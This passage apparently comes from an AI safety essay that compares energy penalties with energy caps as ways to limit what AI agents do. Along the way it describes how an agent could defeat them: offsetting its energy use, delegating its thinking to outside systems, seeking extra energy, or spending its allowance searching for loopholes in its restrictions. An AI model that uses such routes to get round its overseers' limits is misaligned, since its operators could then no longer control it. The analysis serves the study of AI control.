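Here E is the energy used in the world if the agent acts, and E₀ is the energy that would have been used if it had done nothing. With this baseline, the agent no longer earns a bonus for putting out a star. But no instrument can measure E₀, because it describes something that didn't happen. If the agent had done nothing, its operator might have gone home or switched on another machine. The designer has to choose which to assume, so the penalty depends on that choice as well as on physics.

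The agent could also offset its energy use. Suppose it needs 10 billion joules for a project and shuts down a factory that would have used the same amount. E then equals E₀, so the agent receives no penalty. The designer could prevent this by penalizing each increase and ignoring the savings, but would then have to decide which energy flows the agent caused.

A more serious objection is that an agent can change the world drastically with very little energy. A model uses about the same energy to write 1,000 tokens whether they contain a recipe or forged orders to an army. In the example with the smiles, the penalty helps only because the harmful plan happens to take more energy. Threatening people unless they smile takes no more energy than speaking kindly to them. A reader in the thread about oracles remarked that 100 kilowatt-hours is enough to reorganize a lot of the world. That much energy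 could, in principle, lift almost 3,700 tonnes by ten metres.

### Which problems also affect a cap

An energy cap avoids the incentive to put out stars, because the agent gains nothing by saving energy. It also doesn't require an estimate of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, or rely on the agent to interpret words like "energy" and "consume". Some supporters of energy penalties acknowledge that a very capable AI might develop a new theory of physics in which the penalty no longer meant what its designers intended, but an AI running on a battery would still stop when the battery was empty.

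An agent with an energy cap has a reason to seek more energy, because every extra joule could help it do its task better. Supporters of energy penalties argue that their approach has a major advantage, because an agent would try to preserve a penalty in its own objective but try to get around a limit imposed from outside. Delegation weakens this argument, because an agent can keep its penalty unchanged and still move its thinking elsewhere.

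More efficient hardware weakens an energy cap just as it weakens a fixed penalty. A cap is better at preventing the agent from developing such hardware itself, since an agent limited to 360 million joules can't use a trillion joules to develop it, however large its goal is. But a cap doesn't help when someone else supplies better chips.

*Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* describes running copies of an AI with more and more computing power until one solves the problem. An overseer could choose the energy cap in a similar way. If the first cap was too low and the overseer doubled it each time, the successful copy would have less than twice the energy it needed. This would also adjust the cap to new hardware. But according to the post, nobody knows how much computing power makes an AI dangerous, and the overseer could pass that point before the task was done.

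An energy cap also misses resources that aren't metered. A cap at the wall socket doesn't cover a battery that is already charged or the energy used to train the model. It covers every helper program on the same power supply, but not a model in another data centre. To stop the agent from delegating, the overseer would have to restrict its communications as well as its energy. One reader in the thread about oracles suggested giving the AI only computing power and access to sources that rarely change, which would let it look up facts but not use another system to think for it.

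A cap on energy also lacks the protection that Kinniment describes. An agent that is penalized for the energy it uses to think may stop before it finds a loophole, but a capped agent has no reason to stop before it uses its whole allowance. With 100 kilowatt-hours, an agent running a large language model could generate 200 million tokens while looking for a way around its other restrictions, and a message of a few hundred tokens might be enough to exploit what it found.
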